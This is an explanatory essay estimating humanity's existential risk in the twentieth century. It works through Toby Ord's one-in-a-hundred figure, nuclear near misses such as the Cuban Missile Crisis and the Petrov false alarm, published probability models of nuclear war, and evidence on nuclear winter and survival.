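# How much existential risk did humanity face in the twentieth century?

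## What does a one in a hundred risk for the twentieth century mean?

Humanity had no means of destroying itself until it built the first atomic bombs in 1945. Within a few decades, the United States and the Soviet Union had built so many nuclear weapons that scientists, politicians and philosophers seriously discussed the end of the species. A small field, usually called the study of existential risk, now tries to estimate how likely catastrophes of that size are. Most of its work is about the future, but it has also produced at least one well-known estimate of how likely the twentieth century was to be humanity's last.

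The one in a hundred estimate comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), a conversation with Will MacAskill at a London conference, Ord saw "something like a one in a hundred chance" that humanity would not make it through the twentieth century. Two years later, in *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gave the same number as a "best guess" at the risk of "human extinction or the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation". Both times, he also put the risk for the present century at one in six. The comparison was part of his argument that the twentieth century was the first in which people could have destroyed themselves, and that the risk should be higher in this one because humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. The one in six estimate drew headlines, according to Steven Stern's *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), while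 the one in a hundred estimate gets a single sentence in the book's first chapter.

### What the figure counts

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". By potential he means the value of the best futures still realistically open to humanity. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe in a stated period, here 1900 to 2000.

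The catastrophe can be extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. Unrecoverable collapse is a worldwide loss of civilisation from which the survivors never rebuild. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord sets a very high threshold for this, describing a world with no civilisation anywhere, as 15,000 years ago, whose inhabitants are more likely to die out than to rebuild. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and did not come close to this threshold. A nuclear war that killed billions would not meet it either if New Zealand carried on and its descendants eventually rebuilt the rest of the world. An unrecoverable dystopia is a world that people survive in but can never escape. Ord's example in 2018 was a Nazi Reich that lasted its intended thousand years and then a million more, though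 Ord doubted that the Nazis could have achieved this with the technology they had.

In the book, the one in a hundred covers only extinction and unrecoverable collapse, while the one in six covers all existential risk, including dystopia. The difference may just be loose wording, since MacAskill had asked about existential catastrophe in general in 2018 and Ord gave both numbers in his answer. If Ord is right about the Nazis, including dystopia would hardly change the twentieth-century figure. Anyone who thinks a totalitarian victory in the 1940s could have become permanent would need to raise that figure before comparing it with the one in six.

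The text of chapter 1 gives no calculation for the figure. Ord describes the Cuban Missile Crisis in detail, warns that a nuclear war would not necessarily have ended humanity, and states the total a few pages later. The table of risks in chapter 6 breaks down only the next hundred years. Ord says nobody should expect precise numbers for such complex and unprecedented risks, but he gives numbers anyway because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 percent to 99 percent.

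Ord writes in the caption to the table that each entry could easily be three times too high or too low. Nothing suggests that his sentence about the twentieth century is any firmer, and if it isn't, one in a hundred means somewhere between one in 300 and one in 33. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, found even this margin surprisingly narrow, and thought that a person might still be unsure of the order of magnitude after years of study. A reader replied under the post that rounding alone produces a factor of three. A number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by the square root of ten, about 3.16, in either direction. So the claim, still a substantial one, is that the risk was nearer to one in a hundred than to one in ten or one in a thousand.

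It would be useful to have a second opinion, and at first sight there are several. Aird (2020) collected published estimates in a database, which includes, at second hand, the three best-known writers on the subject before Ord:

- The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was perhaps as high as 70 percent. That leaves at least 30 percent for extinction, or about 7 percent a century if the rate is constant.
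- Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", put the chance of an existential disaster at 25 percent or more in 2002. The database gives no period for it.
- The cosmologist Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of this century, in a book of 2003. A civilisation that fell and later recovered would count as a failure for Rees and not for Ord.

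All three estimates were forecasts, and they covered different outcomes. The closest match to Ord's number in the database is MacAskill's 1 percent for existential risk, which is also for the twenty-first century. None of these estimates can be used to confirm or contradict a figure for the twentieth century.

### A probability for something that did not happen

Giving a probability to a catastrophe that we know did not happen is puzzling, because in one sense the probability is zero.

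The other sense, retrospective probability, can be illustrated with a die. 80,000 Hours use one to explain how evidence changes a probability. The chance of having rolled a two is one in six, but it rises to one in three for someone who learns that the number was even. If a two means death and the player rolls a five, the chance of a two given that result is zero, but the player still ran a one in six risk. A retrospective probability measures that risk by taking account of the die and leaving out the result. Rees, in a passage quoted in University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, described Russian roulette, which has the same odds, as "an imprudent – indeed blazingly foolish – gamble to have taken". The past tense is important because he is judging a gamble that is already over.

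Suppose next that somebody picks up the die afterwards and finds twos on three of its faces. The player's estimate of one in six was reasonable on the evidence available, but given what we know now, the right answer is one in two. Ord's figure for the century is also an estimate made in hindsight. It is his degree of belief in 2020, with many of the archives open, about how dangerous the situation had really been. Such an estimate can be higher or lower than the one that was reasonable at the time. On Cuba, for example, Ord thinks the American participants were somewhat too gloomy given what they knew, and about right given what came out later.

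Someone who knew the exact force and angle of the throw could have predicted the five, and for that person a two was never possible. So a retrospective probability depends on which facts we treat as luck. Everyone agrees on this for dice, but not for history. Two historians who agree about every document could still give different odds if one thinks it was luck that a cool-headed officer was aboard a particular submarine and the other thinks navies arrange for that.

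Humanity's survival is only weak evidence about how large the risk was. If the risk was 1 percent, humanity had a 99 percent chance of surviving, and if it was 10 percent, a 90 percent chance. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. We also can't test Ord's guess the way we test a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rains on days with a 30 percent forecast, because there was only one twentieth century. An argument for any particular number has to rely on the details of what could have gone wrong.

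### What goes into the total

The arithmetic is simple. For each possible cause, take the chance that the event happens during the century and multiply it by the chance that the event, if it happens, is terminal. Then add up the causes:

risk ≈ P(event 1) × P(terminal, given event 1) + P(event 2) × P(terminal, given event 2) + …

The sum is approximate because it double-counts cases in which two terminal events both happen. This hardly matters when the probabilities are small. Ord told 80,000 Hours that two independent one-in-a-hundred events coincide only one time in 10,000. In the same interview, he applied the formula to nuclear war in the next hundred years. A 5 percent chance of a full-scale war, times a 2 percent chance that such a war would end human potential, gives 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand.

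Humanity's long survival limits how high the total risk from natural hazards can be. Ord puts it below one in a thousand per century and probably nearer one in 10,000. Aird's database lists Ord's estimates for single hazards over the next hundred years: one in 10,000 for supervolcanoes, the same for natural pandemics, and one in a million for asteroids and comets. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives a similar extinction risk for asteroids, between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. The risks from volcanoes and asteroids change little between centuries, so these estimates apply about as well to the twentieth century as to the next hundred years. The pandemic estimate is harder to apply to the past because medicine and travel have changed. Ord's three estimates add up to about two in 10,000, a fiftieth of his one in a hundred for the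 twentieth century.

Before the Trinity test of 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a bomb might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analyzed the problem and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction, but they conceded a "distant probability" that it could spread in some more complicated way than they had allowed for. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. In her account, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and calculations showed it was slightly less.

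Kent does not believe there was any such calculation. The Los Alamos analysis contains no estimate of the risk and no way to derive one. Yet Compton seems never to have corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did make the remark. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

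This case helps clarify what a retrospective probability is. Whether air can burn in this way is a matter of physics, so the outcome of the test didn't depend on luck. The physicists were right to worry until they had done the calculations, but on present knowledge the risk was practically zero. Even Compton's number would be less than a three-thousandth of Ord's total.

Biological weapons are harder to dismiss. The Soviet Union went on developing them for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. In the 2018 conversation, Ord describes a programme with more than 10,000 scientists, an outbreak of smallpox after a weapons test, and a cloud of anthrax that escaped over a city because someone had forgotten to replace a filter. The motive troubles Ord, because a state already committed to deterrence through mutual destruction has some reason to want a disease as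 terrible as it can make. But it is very hard for a disease to reach everyone. Ord mentions uncontacted tribes and researchers in Antarctica as people it might miss, and expects that even a catastrophic release would probably not be an existential catastrophe.

Ord gives no figure for the Soviet programme. The closest estimate in Aird's database is from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who in 2017 put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at about two in a million per year, or one in 5,000 over a century. This estimate deserves little weight. For engineered pandemics in the next hundred years, the database's estimates range from Ord's one in 30 down to two in a million from the critic James Fodor, who counts only extinction. But much of Ord's figure comes from the recent spread of cheap and powerful genetic tools, which Soviet laboratories did not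 have. It is hard to see how biological weapons could have contributed more than a small part of a one in a hundred risk before 2000.

That leaves nuclear war, which Ord, in *The Precipice*, calls the "one dominant risk" of the period. From 1900 to 1945, humanity faced natural hazards and, on a generous estimate of the Nazis' prospects, a small chance of permanent tyranny. At the rates above, 45 years of natural hazards contribute about one in 10,000. Almost all of the one in a hundred risk therefore falls in the nuclear era, the last 55 years of the century. This averages roughly one in 5,500 per year, though the danger was far greater in some weeks than in others.

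If full-scale nuclear war, in which the two superpowers used a large part of their arsenals, accounts for nearly all of the risk, then Ord's figure implies that the chance of such a war multiplied by its terminal share (the chance that it would have been an existential catastrophe) is about 0.01. With the 2 percent terminal share that Ord uses for the coming century, the chance of war would have to have been about 50 percent. With a share of 5 percent, it would have been about 20 percent, and with a share of 10 percent, about 10 percent. Someone who thinks both that the Cold War was fairly stable and that humanity would almost certainly have recovered from the worst it could have produced ought to find one in a hundred too high.

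## How likely was nuclear war between 1945 and 2000?

We can't estimate the chance of nuclear war by counting past cases, because the only one ended in 1945, when one country had the bomb and nobody could strike back in kind. The evidence since then consists of near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear war if one or a few more things had gone differently. The most dangerous was probably the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and most estimates for the whole period depend heavily on how dangerous it was.

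### Cuba as a chain of events

American aircraft had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles being installed in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery on Monday 22 October, blockaded the island, and put US nuclear forces on their highest alert yet. The crisis peaked on Saturday and ended on Sunday morning, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would remove the missiles. Ord describes three steps in the main route to war: an American attack on Cuba, a Soviet nuclear strike on the attackers, and escalation to full-scale war.

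The attack nearly happened. On Saturday a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. According to Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack the responsible missile site if this happened, but Kennedy now had second thoughts. He instead sent a secret ultimatum that the United States would attack if the Soviets did not agree within 24 hours to withdraw the missiles, or if another plane was lost. Khrushchev could not guarantee that no more planes would be lost. A Soviet general had fired on the U-2 against his orders, and he had even less control over the Cuban gunners, who had already hit a low-flying plane. The attack would have gone ahead if Kennedy had kept to the agreed plan, or if Cuban gunners had shot down a plane on Sunday.

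During the Cuban Missile Crisis, there were 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba, more than 90 of them for tactical weapons meant to destroy an invasion fleet. American leaders assumed that the Soviets would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned of the danger to an invading force only in January 1992. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*, by people who were sitting next to him when he found out, says he turned pale and asked the interpreters to check the translation.

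It is less clear that Soviet troops would have used these weapons. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, the local commander could have launched them without further codes from Moscow. But after Kennedy's speech Khrushchev forbade their use without his explicit permission, and Hellman notes that the warheads were probably stored separately from the weapons, though within easy reach. So the weapons would have been used only if Khrushchev gave permission or officers under attack disobeyed him. Khrushchev feared such disobedience, with good reason after Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without his permission.

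For the last link, Ord thinks an American nuclear response was extremely likely and would probably have gone beyond Cuba, since the United States had plans only for full-scale nuclear war. Kennedy had promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a nation in the Western Hemisphere. It is debatable whether that covered a short-range weapon fired at troops on a Cuban beach, so he may have had some room to hold back. The Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents* reported that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later doubted that leaders would all turn to a full-scale war plan after a limited exchange. This link has the least evidence because no leader has ever had to make that decision.

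Small disagreements about the chance of each link lead to large ones about the chance of full-scale war. If each of the three links had an 80 percent chance, the overall chance was 51 percent. At 50 percent each it was 12.5 percent, and at 20 percent each it was less than 1 percent.

### What happened on submarine B-59

War could also have started without an invasion. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships trapped one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. In the best-known account, from the signals intelligence officer Vadim Orlov, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought that war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. Ord writes that on the other submarines this would have been enough to fire the torpedo, but Vasili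 Arkhipov, a senior officer of the flotilla, happened to be on board B-59 and refused.

Other witnesses gave different accounts. In a 1997 talk published by the National Security Archive (2022), Arkhipov placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced at night to recharge its batteries. He said American planes passed 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and cannon firing, and suggested that a captain in that position could have dived and treated it as war. He did not describe his own role. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky called for a dive and for the torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. According to Ketov, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

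Two officers who were aboard give a third version, which Peace News summarises from Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. They remember Savitsky ordering the torpedo readied while the submarine was still underwater, then changing his mind. One of them says Savitsky gave a second order on the surface, which Arkhipov stopped after an American destroyer flashed an apology. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that in some accounts the submarine was never close to firing. Its captain had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, which they had not done.

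For B-59 to have fired, Arkhipov would have had to be on another submarine in Orlov's version, and the stairway would have had to be clear in Ketov's. Hellman suggests about a 25 percent chance that B-59 would have fired, assuming each of two officers had an even chance of agreeing. That calculation has no basis if there was no vote, though a blocked stairway is hardly a more reassuring safeguard than a vote. Ord accepts that much about the incident is unknown and that Savitsky might have backed down without Arkhipov.

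### The odds people gave

Kennedy and several of his advisers gave numerical estimates of the danger. Ord reports those of Kennedy and Paul Nitze, and Hellman reports those of Bundy and Douglas Dillon.

| Who | Odds | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, president | one in three to even | war with the Soviet Union |
| Paul Nitze, adviser | 10 percent | nuclear war |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | one in 100 | a nuclear exchange |
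| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | no "real risk" | a nuclear exchange |
| Toby Ord, looking back in 2020 | 10 to 50 percent | nuclear war with the Soviet Union |

Kennedy and Bundy sat in the same meetings, but their estimates of the odds differ by a factor of up to fifty. Part of the gap may come from the wording. Ord takes Kennedy to have meant nuclear war, but Hellman, citing the same speechwriter's memoir, reports only the odds "of war", which could have begun without nuclear weapons. The rest of the gap seems to be real disagreement. Nitze gave his figure the day after the crisis ended and thought everyone else on the council would have given a higher one. If Dillon's later recollection is accurate, Nitze was clearly wrong about him.

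Ord's range is close to Kennedy's and Nitze's. He thinks they were too pessimistic at the time, but that later discoveries about the tactical weapons, Khrushchev's weak control over his forces, and the submarine B-59 make up for this. Daniel Ellsberg worked on the crisis as a Pentagon consultant. In a passage quoted in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he puts the risk on the Saturday itself above Nitze's one in ten, partly because the Cuban gunners were "improving every hour".

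Some of the later evidence suggests lower odds, however. The same historical work that revealed the tactical weapons also revealed Khrushchev's order against using them, and the B-59 story is now less certain than it was when Ord wrote his introduction around it. The tactical weapons are the strongest reason for raising the odds, but the lower half of Ord's range still seems easier to defend than the upper half, which requires each of the three links to have had a probability well above 50%.

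Another reason for caution is that people may give war higher odds when they consider the possible paths to it separately. In an experiment published in 2001, Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts for retrospective odds on how the Cuban crisis could have ended. Experts who first broke the more violent outcomes down into separate possibilities gave them higher total odds than experts who judged them as a single group. Reading about the crisis one close call at a time may well have the same effect. This doesn't tell us which answer is right, since people who consider "war" as a whole may forget some of the ways it could start.

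### False alarms and Able Archer

War could also have begun because one side mistakenly thought it was under attack. In 1979, data simulating a massive Soviet missile strike appeared on American warning displays as if it were real. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported five incoming American missiles after sunlight set off its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had no hard evidence and was breaking standard procedure (Lundgren, 2013, *What Are the Odds?*). He had "a funny feeling in my gut", and it seemed illogical to him that the United States would attack with only five missiles.

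Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise held in November 1983. In the older account, which Lundgren follows, Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a first strike. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the scare is largely a myth and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. If he is right, Able Archer should not be counted as a near miss.

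### Luck or safeguards

McNamara thought Kennedy and Khrushchev were "lucky as well as wise" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012). Scholars have since argued about how much was luck. A Chatham House study, co-written by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has collected similar cases. In one, on the same Saturday in 1962, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect it. Sagan writes that the only remaining control over those missiles was the discipline of the individual pilots.

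By contrast, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rated them between "not-so-close" and "very distant". He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful, which would make the caution of Petrov and Arkhipov typical rather than lucky.

To decide between the two readings, we would need to know how many safeguards were still intact when each incident ended. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that an accidental launch would require several failures at once and that most past incidents involved only one or two, which favours Tertrais. But it also finds that such failures are routine and that a crisis can weaken several safeguards at once. A count of minor incidents from calm years is therefore weak evidence about the risk during a crisis like the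 one in 1962.

It would also help to know how many other trained officers would have reported Petrov's alarm as false. If nine out of ten would have, the system was working, and the outcome depended less on luck than if only two would have. War games give some evidence, and Hellman cites an American general's description of one in 2018 that ended in "global nuclear war". But players know that nobody will die, so Soviet records of how other duty officers handled false alarms would be better evidence.

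### Attempts to calculate the chance

Most attempts at a calculation produce an annual rate, which then has to be converted into a chance over a longer period. Baum and colleagues give the standard formula. If wars start at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

If the risk of nuclear war averaged 1 percent a year over the 55 years from 1945 to 2000, the chance of at least one nuclear war was 1 − exp(−0.01 × 55), or about 42 percent. Multiplying 1 percent by 55 gives 55 percent, which is too high because it double-counts cases with more than one war. The yearly risk was not constant, but only its average affects the result.

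Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, puts the risk of a major nuclear war today at about 1 percent a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He argues that 10 percent is too high because the world would have had only about one chance in a thousand of getting through 66 years of deterrence. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low because deterrence could then last around a thousand years, with about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he doubts that all fifteen would end peacefully. Over 55 years, his range corresponds to a 17 to 81 percent chance of war.

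The upper limit is sound, but the lower one again depends on how likely the Cuban missile crisis was to lead to war. If there is one such crisis every 66 years, Ord's 10 to 50 percent chance of war in each gives a rate of 0.15 to 0.76 percent a year from these crises alone. Bundy's one in 100 gives only 0.015 percent, well below Hellman's lower limit.

In an earlier model, from 2008, Hellman estimated the probability that a crisis would lead to nuclear war. He put the rate of events that could start a major crisis at 6 percent a year, and assumed that a third of them led to one. He then gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation from there to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives an annual probability of 0.02 to 0.5 percent, or about 1 to 24 percent over 55 years. Hellman called this a lower bound because it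 leaves out every other route to war. Baum and colleagues object that the first two inputs rest on just three events, and that there could easily have been one or five.

Carl Lundgren's estimate is the only one of these that was made for the past. He combines three routes to war:

- **Crises.** Lundgren averages Kennedy's and Bundy's odds to get 21 percent for Cuba, and counts all the other Cold War crises together as one more Cuba. He then lowers the odds because none of them led to a major military attack, and arrives at 14 percent for the two together.
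- **Mishaps.** He starts from a list of 20 American accidents and false alarms, assumes about as many on the Soviet side, adds later discoveries, and weights each by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack. This gives 35 percent for the Cold War.
- **Conventional war.** From the record of wars between great powers before 1945, he estimates how often one would have started without nuclear weapons. He then allows for deterrence and assumes that 65 percent of such wars would have turned nuclear. This gives 19 percent.

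The first two routes give a 44 percent probability of nuclear war, counting only the crises and mishaps that actually happened. Lundgren's full estimate is 61 percent, which also allows for conventional war and for crises and mishaps that could have happened but didn't. The 61 percent figure is the relevant one for a retrospective probability, because the Cold War could have included another crisis like Cuba, for example in 1980.

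Both figures depend heavily on Lundgren's assumptions. When he halves all ten of his main inputs, the 61 percent falls to 16, and when he doubles them, it rises to 95. The Petrov incident affects the estimates more than any other observation. Lundgren counts it as the one known case in which a command system mistook a mishap for an attack, because procedure required Petrov to report the alarm as real, although he correctly called it false. Without this incident, the mishap estimate drops from 35 to 15 percent, and the combined estimate drops from 44 to about 27 percent. The estimates therefore depend partly on the dispute over luck and safeguards, and a reader who agrees with Tertrais about Petrov should accept less than half of Lundgren's mishap risk.

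Leaving out Able Archer, by contrast, lowers the mishap estimate only to 33 percent. In a model like this, including a near miss that ended well raises the estimate by adding an occasion for disaster, but lowers it by adding evidence that such occasions can pass safely. Here the two effects nearly cancel out.

Baum and colleagues have assembled more evidence than Hellman or Lundgren, with 60 historical incidents and 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start. The scenarios include deliberate first strikes and attacks by a state that wrongly believes it is retaliating. Baum and colleagues decline to give a probability because they would need to know how close each incident came to war, which experts dispute, and they think any overall estimate would involve considerable guesswork.

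Their caution about choosing a number is reasonable, but some estimates are still more plausible than others. Putting the chance of nuclear war over the whole period below about 5 percent means accepting something like Bundy's odds for Cuba and Tertrais's view of nearly everything else. Putting it above 60 percent means accepting Lundgren's reading of the Petrov incident and a substantial risk of a third conventional world war. An estimate between 10 and 50 percent fits the evidence better than either.

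The chance of full-scale nuclear war should be somewhat lower. Lundgren's model doesn't allow for a nuclear war staying limited, and in his later estimate Hellman treats "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" as the same thing. But in 2008 Hellman put the chance that the first use of a nuclear weapon in a crisis would lead to full-scale war at only 10 to 50 percent. The reduction applies mainly to crises like the Cuban missile crisis, where the first weapon used might have been a single torpedo or a short-range missile. A government that launched because of a false alarm would have believed that a nuclear attack was already on its way, so it would have had much less reason to hold back.

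## Would a nuclear war have ended humanity?

A full-scale nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people directly. To end humanity, it would also have had to kill people, or destroy civilisation for good, in countries where no bombs fell. Scientists have proposed three main ways this could happen: radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer, and nuclear winter.

### Fallout and the ozone layer

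Nuclear explosions throw radioactive debris into the air, and this fallout can drift a long way before it comes down. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), people in Melbourne, among the last alive, wait for it to reach them. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) describes how the book fed public dread, and how the fear of extinction shifted to other dangers once scientists understood that fallout is limited in area, duration and strength. The most radioactive debris comes down within about a day, close to the explosion. Ord told 80,000 Hours that even the fallout from every weapon at the height of the Cold War would not really have threatened the species.

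In the 1970s the worry shifted to the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin. Nuclear explosions produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone if they reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. A scientist interviewed by the Future of Life Institute said that the US National Academy of Sciences identified this danger about five years before anyone described nuclear winter. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell imagined that only "a republic of insects and grass" would remain after a nuclear war.

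*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates a war between the United States and Russia that destroys about 75 percent of the world's ozone at the worst point. Six to ten years after the war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. But smoke blocks so much sunlight in the first years that the model gives about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths over 15 years than without a war. That calculation leaves out deaths from the war itself and from famine, and nobody has yet worked out what so much ultraviolet light would do to crops. Ozone loss could make a famine worse, but it seems unlikely to kill everyone.

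### How nuclear winter works

The idea of nuclear winter came out of research on the dinosaurs. When a group at Berkeley found evidence that an asteroid had killed them, atmospheric scientists began to ask what smoke and dust from a nuclear war might do. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first results in 1983. National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, traces the process from explosions to famine:

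1. Heat from the explosions sets fire to material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm with a strong column of rising air.
2. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays low. Soot that gets higher absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. In the stratosphere it can spread around the world and stay for years.
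3. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools quickly and rainfall changes.
4. Crops ripen more slowly in the cold, while the growing season gets shorter, so harvests shrink or fail.
5. Countries with food stop exporting it, and people starve far from the war.

In the most severe scenario in the recent famine modelling, 4,400 weapons hit cities and industry and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Three to four years later, the world's main crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories. The explosions kill about 360 million people, but famine kills many more. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite the resulting estimate of more than five billion deaths. The model assumes that all international food trade stops, yet roughly a billion people still have enough to eat at the end of the second year.

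The main dispute is about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the published studies largely agree that a large amount there would cool the whole planet. But Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, predicts that far less would get there than university scientists do. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (Grilo, 2024) converts both sides' results into soot per kiloton of explosive yield, and the higher figure is 68 times the lower one.

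Ross thinks the disagreement follows institutional interests, since the laboratories design the weapons for a nuclear first strike and severe cooling would undermine the case for one. The critics have accused nuclear winter researchers of being politically motivated since the 1980s. Neither charge is evidence of how well a modern city burns. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it higher, as the theory predicts. But those fires put up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, less than a seven-thousandth of the amount in the severe scenario, and cities may not burn the way forests do.

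The National Academies did not settle the matter. Their committee did no modelling, and Congress had not asked it to study fallout. It found that uncertainty grows with every step and is especially large for the fires and for how societies would respond. In the abstract of a lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Brian Toon, one of the original nuclear winter researchers, says that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings and that no US agency has set up a research programme. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. For now, a retrospective estimate has to allow for both a severe nuclear winter and a much milder one.

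### The arsenals of 1962 and 1986

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. In 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, there were roughly 29,000, and almost nine in ten were American. A war over Cuba, the most likely nuclear war of the period, would have begun with less than half the peak stockpile.

That doesn't mean it would have produced less than half the smoke. The severe scenario assumes only 4,400 weapons, and even in 1962 the superpowers had several times as many. Once the largest cities are burning, each further warhead adds less smoke. But many of the weapons of 1962 were short-range, and only a small part of the Soviet arsenal could reach the United States, so fewer American cities would have burned than in a war in the 1980s.

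The National Academies criticise older studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which the stockpiles of 1986 could have supplied but today's could not. The committee also thinks each side would be more likely to use about half its weapons than all of them, but half of the 1986 total is still 35,000. The chance that a nuclear war would have ended humanity was probably highest in the 1980s, when the Petrov false alarm happened, and somewhat lower in 1962. However, 1962 was worse in one respect, because no government knew that burning cities might cause a worldwide famine, so none had that reason to spare cities or store food.

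### Who would have survived

Ord's main example of a refuge is New Zealand. It is far from the likely targets, the sea around it keeps its climate mild, and its people could fish. They might lose imported microprocessors, but Ord sees no clear reason why their industrial society would collapse. The south-east of Australia has similar advantages, though Ord recalls that Sydney was on the Soviet target list and Melbourne was not.

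The famine modelling supports this. In the severe scenario, as Grilo points out, Australia's output of major crops and sea fish in the second year is 24 percent higher than normal, because the cooler weather suits its wheat. This result depends on using spring wheat to represent all wheat. A country with food would also probably have to cope with many refugees. But the model would have to be very wrong about the whole region for nobody to survive there.

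Scouras concludes that there is "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". Ord found it more persuasive that current nuclear winter researchers, who might be expected to be the most pessimistic, don't predict extinction and say they can't see how it would happen.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, asked Luke Oman, who co-wrote an influential 2007 study of nuclear winter, how likely the study's scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot was to leave no one alive. Oman put the chance between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. He expected survivors to live mainly by fishing and a less productive kind of farming, and thought that a few thousand people would be enough to continue the species. Oman also asked two colleagues, who replied "very close to 0" and "very low probability".

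Oman based the estimate on the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which humans survived. Some evidence at the time suggested that the eruption had nearly wiped them out, and Oman said that if it had done so with less cooling than he had assumed, the risk from nuclear winter would be significantly higher. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that newer evidence makes the near-extinction unlikely, which removes that reason for thinking the risk is higher. But if Toba cooled the planet much less than a severe nuclear winter would, surviving it is only weak evidence that humans would survive a nuclear winter.

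Shulman made the more general objection that when an estimate is this low, the chance that the model is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. If there is a 1 percent chance that nuclear winter would be much worse than Oman thinks, and a 10 percent chance that such a winter would kill everyone, this adds one in 1,000 to the risk, ten times Oman's higher figure.

Luisa Rodriguez asked how many people would need to survive a catastrophe for humanity to avoid extinction. After a catastrophe that killed 90 percent of today's population, wrecked infrastructure and caused a nuclear winter, Rodriguez thinks extinction within about a generation would be very unlikely. If 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people, it would still be fairly unlikely. Rodriguez estimates that the chance of extinction passes 50 percent somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Leftover food and supplies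 would give people time to learn to farm and fish, and the climate would recover within about ten years.

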